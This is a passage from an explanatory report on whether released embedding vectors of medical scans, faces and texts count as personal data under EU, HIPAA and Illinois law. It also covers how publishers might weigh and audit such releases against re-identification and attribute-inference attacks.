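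An attacker's apparent lack of interest carries little weight, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A contractual promise is weaker than a legal prohibition. If a European hospital copied PhysioNet's conditions, it could count the limits on access, but a signed promise not to identify patients could only supplement its technical measures. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* adds that even a legal prohibition counts only if it is a barrier in practice.

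Anonymous data can become personal again as attacks improve. For example, a hospital that relied on small random noise to anonymize its vectors should reassess them because of Wang and colleagues' denoising attack.

### Two criteria: isolation and linkage

The EDPB offers three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A publisher can safely treat data as anonymous if the data meet all three.

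Data meet the first criterion if no combination of values is unique to one person. A release with one vector per person will almost always fail, because even if a publisher rounded each entry of a 64-entry vector to one of two values, 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) combinations would be possible. The entries probably count as attributes of a person even if a single entry has no meaning on its own, because the EDPB counts images as part of a person's record, and a single pixel has no more meaning.

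The linkage criterion depends on what other data exist. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes it as whether a record can be linked "with certainty or high likelihood" to one in another dataset that concerns the same person. The EDPB expects data to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the person. Its example is a bodily state that many patients share and that changes over time. Anatomy changes slowly, which helps explain why Bajar and colleagues could match brain scans taken at least a year apart.

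Adding noise will not easily satisfy this criterion. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways, so it is hard to tell when the inaccuracies are large enough. Choosing recipients carefully may not be enough either. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping relatives off the list of recipients for genomic data does not rule out someone using the relatives' genetic information. The same applies to a second scan in another clinic's archive.

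### Whose record does an inference come from?

Data fail the No Inference criterion if someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the released data, and could not have come from general knowledge or data about the general population.

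In the EDPB's example of the last condition, a bank finds from old loan records that customers with certain attributes often fail to repay, so it rates a new applicant with those attributes as a high risk. The rating is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal data, because the applicant was never in them.

The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference about a person relies on their record by removing that record from the data and repeating the release process. If the inference works equally well from the new release and the original, it comes from the population. If it works only from the original, it relies on the person's record.

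This is easy to apply when a frozen encoder processes each input separately, because A(D′) is then the released file without Smith's row. A recipient might train a probe for smoking on released X-ray vectors. If the recipient runs the probe on a new patient's X-ray, deleting Smith's row from the release would hardly change the prediction, so the inference comes from the population. If the recipient runs the same probe on Smith's own vector, the inference relies on his record, because the probe would have no input without his row. That inference violates the criterion if someone can also work out that the row is his.

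If an insurer uses the vector for Smith's neighbourhood to guess that he is obese, the guess also relies on information about the population, so it would not make the neighbourhood vectors personal data. The guess itself becomes personal data once the insurer attaches it to Smith, so the insurer has to follow the GDPR even if the publisher does not have to.

Averages can also reveal one person's data. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, and an internal report gives the total for five of them, so anyone with both can subtract to find the sixth salary. Similarly, if a hospital releases the average a of six patients' vectors and the average b of five of them, the sixth patient's vector is exactly 6a − 5b. Adding noise to the averages would prevent an exact answer.

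An attack counts even if it works against only one person in the dataset, provided the attacker has good reason to trust that result. The EDPB does not count an attack that gets one employee's salary right if the attacker can't tell which employee it is. A probe's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide whether an embedding is personal data. Results at each level of confidence, which Francis and Wagner want researchers to report, would be much more useful.

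### What happens after a failed criterion

Data can fail a criterion without being personal. Even if a vector is unique, a recipient needs another record to compare it with before they can tell whose it is. The publisher must therefore also ask whether anyone could use the isolated record, perhaps with linked data, to distinguish a person and treat them differently. If the vectors can be linked to another dataset, the publisher tests the combined data against the three criteria again. For example, linking two collections of brain scans might identify nobody if both are anonymous, but it would identify the patients if one collection included names.

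The EDPB treats data as plainly personal, without further analysis, if they contain pseudonyms that someone can easily reverse to find an identifier. Embeddings of short clinical notes come close to this, since Morris and colleagues recovered most of the full names in the notes they tested from the embeddings.

The publisher can take two approaches. Under the simplified approach, it treats the data as personal if anybody could identify a patient, ignoring differences in what people have access to. Under the contextual approach, it considers each likely holder separately. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the publisher may overlook someone's capabilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. The EDPB suggests that a publisher could start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a possible attack.

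Everyone has the same access to the vectors in a public file, so the contextual approach can help only if few people have the matching records. A hospital might argue that only a handful of clinics hold second scans of its patients, and that medical secrecy stops them from matching those scans to the vectors. That argument is possible under the draft, but the hospital would need evidence for it and would have to allow for future leaks. In the EDPB's own example of the contextual approach, a research institute assesses patient data that it has not published and keeps under strong security.

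The risk of identification must also be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. Rubab and colleagues, for instance, could name people from their face templates far more often when those people had many photographs than when they had only one. A file that mixes the two groups counts as containing personal data unless the publisher handles them separately.

Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous. The case did not concern embeddings.

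### An attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not have become personal for one holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This would have contradicted the EDPB's position on people who pass data on, and made it easier for a company to publish vectors that it could not itself match to anyone.

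The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states have agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They announced this position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations over the final law cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the existing definition still applies.

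### Face templates and other sensitive data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm their unique identification. A face template closely fits this definition. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs are not automatically biometric data. A company can therefore store a staff photograph without falling under the biometric rule, but it needs an exception once it computes a template to recognise the person.

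Regulators have already ruled on face templates. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for collecting billions of photographs from the internet and converting the faces into codes that its customers could search. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022 for the same kind of processing.

It is less clear whether a general image embedding can be biometric data. CLIP processes the whole picture and was not designed to recognise people, which suggests that its embeddings cannot be. But the definition depends partly on whether the data allow identification, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sony and colleagues matched most same-person pairs with a large version of CLIP, while George and colleagues matched few with a small one. Whether Article 9 applies also depends on purpose. LAION published its vectors for research on images and text, but someone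 who searched them for one woman's face would be trying to identify her and would struggle to argue that the article did not apply.

Article 9 applies more directly to vectors of medical scans, because it also covers health data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health can also count as health data. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2022, in a case where the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A probe that detects illness from ordinary photographs could therefore produce health data about people who never disclosed any.

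People can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. KC and colleagues explain that erasing data from a trained model is difficult because the model does not store what it has memorised as separate records. An embedding file usually has a row for each picture or text, so the publisher can find and delete the relevant row, at least in its own copy.

### Two routes under US health law

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them. De-identified data fall outside its privacy rule. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the point of de-identification as "legal rather than technical". HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify data.

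Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, most dates, record numbers, full-face photographs, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. The hospital would almost certainly have to remove a face template. A brain-scan vector is harder to classify, because the list does not mention embeddings and it is debatable whether such a vector is a "unique identifying characteristic".

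The US health department's 2012 guidance makes Safe Harbor easier to use, because under it a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has heard of re-identification studies. A hospital could therefore read Bajar and colleagues' results and still rely on Safe Harbor, if its vectors are not on the rule's list of identifiers. In Europe, the hospital would have to weigh the same study as part of the evidence.

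The second route, Expert Determination, is closer to the EDPB's contextual approach. A qualified expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. An expert could use a linkability score like the one Bajar and colleagues computed as evidence. When a hospital puts vectors online for anyone to download, the anticipated recipients include people who hold other scans of its patients.

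### Face signatures in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest state laws on biometrics. It covers scans of face geometry and any information based on such a scan that is used to identify someone, however a company has converted or stored it. A company needs written consent to collect such data and consent to disclose it, and may not sell it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated violations of the same kind against one person count only once. The law excludes photographs, X-rays, MRI scans and information captured from patients in a health-care setting, so it offers little protection against a release of medical vectors.

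A federal appeals court applied this law to something very like an embedding in Zellmer v. Meta Platforms (2024). Facebook had converted faces in uploaded photographs into strings of numbers called "face signatures" and compared them with templates of its users. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. The court ruled for Meta because the signatures could not identify people who had no account. Facebook kept each signature for a fraction of a second, and on the evidence in the case, nobody could recover information about the person from the numbers.

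A published face template differs on both points. It stays available as long as anyone keeps a copy, and Han and colleagues' attack can turn it into a face that other recognition systems often accept as the right person. A court that heard this evidence could reach a different result under the same definition.

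## Should releasing embeddings be treated as a dual-use decision?

A publisher who may legally release embeddings still has to decide whether to do so. Researchers in fields such as biology call work dual-use when the same properties serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, and they weigh the harm before they publish. No researcher who studies attacks on embeddings appears to apply the term to releasing vectors. Bajar and colleagues come closest when they write that brain MRI has a "dual nature", because a scan that helps doctors diagnose a patient can also identify that patient. The case for treating a release as dual-use therefore has to draw on their findings and those of others.

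### The case for caution

Embeddings are useful because a short program can use them to find similar people or predict a property that nobody recorded. A researcher looking for patients with early dementia and an insurer who wants to deny them coverage would run the same program on the same numbers, so the publisher cannot block the insurer without also blocking the researcher.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on publication norms for AI research, compares AI with fields that have faced such choices for longer. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker and allows time for a fix before telling the public. This would not work for released embeddings, because nobody can repair the copies that other people have downloaded.

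A release can become riskier without a new attack if the encoder becomes easier to get. When Sellergren and colleagues published their X-ray vectors in 2023, outsiders had to apply to use the encoder. Now anyone who logs in and accepts the conditions can get a version of it immediately, according to Google's *CXR Foundation model card*.

The people in the data bear the risk, and few of them chose it. *Global healthcare fairness* (Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which most patients wanted to know how their health information would be used. They were comfortable sharing it with their own hospital but not with companies, which can download published embeddings like anyone else.

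Some researchers already recommend restricting releases. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a comparison of 25 language models and encoders, advises sharing derived embeddings only under research-use conditions and not treating them as anonymised. George and colleagues add that companies using general image encoders lack "a calibrated way" to certify that a use is safe.

### The case for openness

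Seastedt and colleagues make the fullest argument on the other side, although they wrote about health data in general. Their main example is MIMIC, a database of more than 50,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, which researchers have used in thousands of publications. They argue that limits on sharing would slow medical research and do the most harm in poorer countries. Medical knowledge has come largely from studies of white men in a few rich countries, and stricter rules would make it harder for hospitals elsewhere to add their patients' data to shared datasets.

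The researchers also looked for cases of people being re-identified from open health data. They reviewed 65 medical papers and found few reports. They then searched US news from September 2016 to September 2021 and found 186 stories on re-identification. Of these, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. The researchers suggest that criminals prefer to hack hospital servers, where the records include names and financial details.

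The search shows that re-identification from open health data rarely became public. It is weaker evidence that re-identification rarely happened, because an insurer who matched an applicant to a record would have reason to keep quiet, and the applicant might never find out. The search also ended before vec2text and later attacks on embeddings were published. Seastedt worked at the hospital that supplies MIMIC's records, so he was not a neutral judge of MIMIC's value.

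Rui Santos and colleagues described their position as "cautious optimism" in a March 2026 commentary, according to AuntMinnie. They worry that exaggerating the risks would lead to "reflexive distrust" of models that could improve care. But The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) also quotes their call for "pre-deployment risk audits" and "mandatory privacy disclosures", which are similar to what a dual-use approach would require.

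Releasing embeddings is easiest to defend when the source is public and the vectors mostly describe land. Benson and colleagues list agriculture, forestry, hydrology and disaster risk reduction among the fields already using open satellite embeddings, and someone who wants to watch a farm can get the satellite images anyway. With medical vectors, an attacker usually needs a second scan of the same person, which few people have. Some encoders reveal less than others. SAM-Med3D's vectors led to the right patient for only 14% of scans in one brain dataset, though Bajar and colleagues don't consider the encoder safe, because its linkability score on the other dataset was 0.51.

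Both sides accept that the risk can't be eliminated, and they disagree mainly about the default. Seastedt and colleagues would keep sharing unless evidence of harm appears, while a dual-use approach would have the publisher check for possible harm before release. Checking first seems the better default when the source data are private and each vector describes one person, because a publisher can open up a restricted file later but can't take back an open one.

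A full review of embeddings of public satellite images would usually waste time. Partnership on AI warns that reviews can delay harmless work, disadvantage small organisations and give companies an excuse for secrecy, so it suggests a quick way to identify low-risk releases and let them through.

### What the NeurIPS checklist covers

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, has authors complete a checklist. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. For released models with a high risk of "misuse or dual-use", the guidelines recommend measures such as usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. The guidelines do not mention embeddings.

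Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included satellite embeddings of buildings in *GHGbench*, a benchmark for predicting carbon emissions. They answered "N/A", meaning that the paper poses no such risks, because the release contains no generative models, facial recognition or scraped private content. The answer is reasonable in their case. The satellite images are open to everyone, the emissions records come from public disclosures, and the dataset already gives the buildings' coordinates, so the vectors add little. But a hospital could also answer "N/A" for a file of brain-scan vectors, since that contains no generative models, facial recognition or scraped content either.

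*ImmuVis* (2026), which introduces a model for images that map proteins in tissue, also answered "N/A", partly because the model doesn't generate pictures or text, the kinds of output the paper associates with dual-use concerns. Papers about protecting embeddings often give a simpler reason. Shkabrii and colleagues answered "N/A" because they released no data or pre-trained models, and *KINDER* (2026), which proposes another way to remove attributes, gives a similar explanation.

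*AVID* (2026) answered "yes" for its dataset of brain scans, taken while people formed mental images in response to sounds. The researchers replaced names with random codes, removed faces from the anatomical scans and listed disallowed uses. The codes and face removal would not prevent linkage through brain anatomy. These few papers can't show how authors usually respond, but they show that someone can answer the question without considering linkage or attribute inference.

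Some researchers are more cautious about publishing attacks. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes withheld their trained inversion networks but released the code for training and evaluating them. Withholding the networks makes an attack less convenient, but someone with the skill and computing time could use the code to train new ones.

### Choosing how to release

A publisher can do more than choose between an open file and no release. The table compares five options.

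| Release | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Open file | Nothing | Every attack, by anyone |
| Gated file with terms of use | Anonymous downloads | Every attack, by a recipient who breaks the terms or someone who steals a copy |
| Secure research environment | Copying the vectors, and linkage to outside records if the host blocks uploads | Attribute inference inside the environment |
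| Query-only service | Direct attacks on the vectors | Learning about people through repeated queries |
| Trained classifier in place of vectors | Direct attacks on the vectors | Attacks on the training data through the classifier |

Some gates are much stricter than others. Anyone who logs in and accepts the terms can get through Google's gate for CXR Foundation. Access to Stanford AIMI's *chexbench* dataset requires a verified certificate in research ethics and a promise not to run experiments that harm people. PhysioNet's gate for the X-ray vectors is similar, and 295 registered users have viewed that project since February 2023, according to Sellergren and colleagues' project page. That is a small group of possible attackers, and PhysioNet knows who they are. But each of them could still run any attack on a downloaded file, and the gate may have put off some legitimate researchers.

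In a secure research environment, people analyse the vectors on the host's computers and take away only results the host has approved. The most important rule restricts uploads, because an attacker who cannot bring in a named scan has nothing to match the vectors against. This rule also hinders researchers who want to test a classifier on patients from another hospital. Azizi and colleagues suggest combining controlled-access environments for retinal images with methods that weaken identity information. *Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing* describes EUCAIM, a European infrastructure for cancer images that includes anonymisation and automated checks of re-identification risk.

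If a query-only service let a user submit a named patient's scan and returned the most similar record, it would link that record to the patient. It is safer to return a prediction about the submitted scan, or totals over many patients, and to limit the number of queries.

Publishing a classifier avoids releasing any individual's vector. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* tested whether an attacker could use a published model to recover the embeddings of its training images, and then the images themselves. The tests covered 16 encoders and seven datasets of X-ray, tissue and eye images. X-ray embeddings were the easiest to recover, but none of the rebuilt images were recognisable. The complete attack failed when the published model was only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder.

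A classifier can still reveal who was in its training data. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) summarises a study by Moritz Knolle and colleagues, who found that underrepresented groups may face higher risks. They attacked models trained on seven medical datasets. Many of the attacks failed, but Hellmich (2026) reports that some patients "could be linked to the models with near-100 percent certainty". Daniel Rückert, one of the senior authors, called this "not a tolerable risk". Imperial College London says that common privacy measures can underestimate the risk to an individual, and recommends training with differential privacy. A hospital that publishes a classifier should therefore check the risk to the most exposed patients as well as the average risk.

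### Encryption and secret transformations

Encryption does not protect embeddings from the recipients of a release, who need the key to read the vectors. With the key, each recipient could run the same attacks as on an unencrypted file. Encryption can protect a stored database, because the encrypted vectors look like random bytes to anyone without the key. The owner can also delete vectors by destroying the key, which Chakraborttii and colleagues tried with AES-256, a standard cipher.

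Some owners might instead transform the vectors in a secret way that keeps them searchable. One proposal is to multiply every vector z by a secret positive number c. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to length 1:

cz / ‖cz‖ = z / ‖z‖

With c = 5, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4). An attacker who doesn't know c can compute the new vector's length, which is 5, and divide by it to recover (0.6, 0.8).

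A secret rotation Q is harder to undo. It leaves every similarity unchanged, because

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

so search still works if the owner also rotates each query. For vectors with 1,536 entries, an attacker with 1,536 suitable pairs of original and rotated vectors could solve for Q exactly. An attacker with no pairs might be able to estimate it with Dar's method, which matches clusters of vectors from two encoders, given enough vectors on similar subjects.

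A hospital could publish rotated vectors and keep the rotation Q secret. Researchers could train classifiers on the vectors but could not apply them to a new patient without the hospital's help. However, an attacker who knew which rows belonged to some of the patients, and whether those patients smoked, could still train a probe on those rows and use it to predict whether the others smoked. Rotation doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear probe, because training finds weights that are rotated in the same way.

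Feng and colleagues propose replacing each document's stored vector with vectors of questions the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and a program groups similar ones and picks one at random from each group. The owner stores the vectors of the chosen questions in shuffled order, along with a list that links each one to its document. When the researchers attacked these vectors with vec2text, the reconstructions scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words they share with the original documents. The score rose to 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search quality was about the same as without protection.

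Even so, a question such as "How should this patient's HIV treatment change during pregnancy?" would disclose that the patient has HIV and is pregnant, even if it shared few words with the original note. The method is also suited only to search, because researchers who want to study the documents would have vectors of questions instead.

### An example audit for a hospital

Bajar and colleagues suggest their linkability comparison as a "practical audit" that hospitals could run before sharing embeddings. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* describes RIMEDA, a broader procedure for grading a dataset's risk that also considers what attackers know and how the institution protects its data.

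Suppose a hospital wants to publish brain-scan vectors for dementia research. The file has one vector for each of 2,000 patients, with the patient's diagnosis, sex and five-year age band. The hospital also has later scans of 600 of these patients, which it will not release. There are no agreed thresholds for auditing such a release, so a hospital would have to justify the numbers chosen in this example.

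The hospital first checks the metadata released with the vectors, because an attacker can search it without understanding embeddings. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* reports that two of 3,662 participants in eight datasets were potentially identifiable from their metadata. In one dataset, the study's check flagged a 34-year-old man with a doctorate and 28 years of education. If fewer than ten patients share a combination of diagnosis, sex and age band, the hospital merges some categories.

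To test linkage, the hospital embeds the 600 later scans and searches for each patient among the 2,000 vectors. It then removes that patient's vector and searches again to measure how often the attack returns a match for someone who isn't there. It sets the similarity cut-off so that this happens for only 6 of the 600 patients (1%). Suppose that, with the patients' own vectors present, the attack matches 90 patients (15%) correctly and none wrongly. Random guessing would correctly match 0.05%.

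An attacker's confidence in a match would depend on what share of their own patients were in the file. A clinic with 600 of its 1,200 patients in the release could expect 90 correct matches and 6 false ones, so 94% would be right. If the clinic had 12,000 patients, with 600 still in the release, it could expect 114 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones, and only 44% would be right. The larger clinic could raise the cut-off to get fewer but more reliable matches. The hospital should not publish an open file in either case.

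The hospital also needs baselines to find out where the signal comes from. It repeats the attack with a few anatomical measurements in place of the embeddings. If they work equally well, changing the encoder may not help much. It also compares pairs of scans from one machine with pairs from different machines, in case the attack works partly by identifying the scanner.

If the attack had matched nobody, the hospital still could not assume that the risk was zero. With 600 patients tested and no matches, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

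1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%, which would be 10 of the 2,000 patients. This also assumes that the 600 are typical of the rest and that no attacker has a better method.

For attribute inference, the hospital has to compare the attack with what the diagnosis already reveals. He and colleagues show that the best AUC anyone can get from the diagnosis alone is

1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the share of people with the attribute who have the diagnosis, minus the share of people without the attribute who have it. For the chest tubes and collapsed lungs in their X-rays, β is 0.77, so the limit is 0.885. The embeddings they treated with LEACE passed this comparison, but the AUC among patients with the same diagnosis was still 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

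The hospital therefore tests each attribute it worries about, such as past heavy drinking, separately among patients with and without dementia. It uses both linear probes and neural networks. If the neural networks can predict an attribute that the linear probes can't, He and colleagues recommend non-linear erasure, access restrictions or data use agreements.

Finally, the hospital tries to rebuild the scans and checks whether the reconstructions resemble the right patients' scans more than an average brain of the same age and sex. The table shows what each result would support.

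| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten patients share a combination of details | Merge categories before any release |
| The attack makes confident, correct matches | No open file; use a secure environment that blocks uploads |
| No confident matches among the 600 patients | Gated release with terms of use, if the other tests also go well |
| AUC for a sensitive attribute clearly above 0.6 within either diagnosis group | Erase the attribute and test again, or use a secure environment |
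| Rebuilt scans resemble the right patients | Apply at least the same restrictions as for the scans |
| Researchers need only a dementia classifier | Publish a linear classifier trained with differential privacy |

The hospital should also look at who the 90 matched patients are. If many belong to a small minority, deleting their vectors would protect them but leave their group with even less data, the harm Seastedt and colleagues want to avoid. A secure environment would let the hospital keep the vectors in the dataset with less risk.

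Partnership on AI suggests that researchers set a date to review a release decision. The hospital could rerun its audit every year with the latest attacks. If the vectors failed the audit and were held in a secure environment, the hospital could shut off access the same day. If it had released them as a gated file, it could stop new downloads and ask known recipients to delete their copies. If it had released them openly, it could not reach most of the people who had downloaded them.
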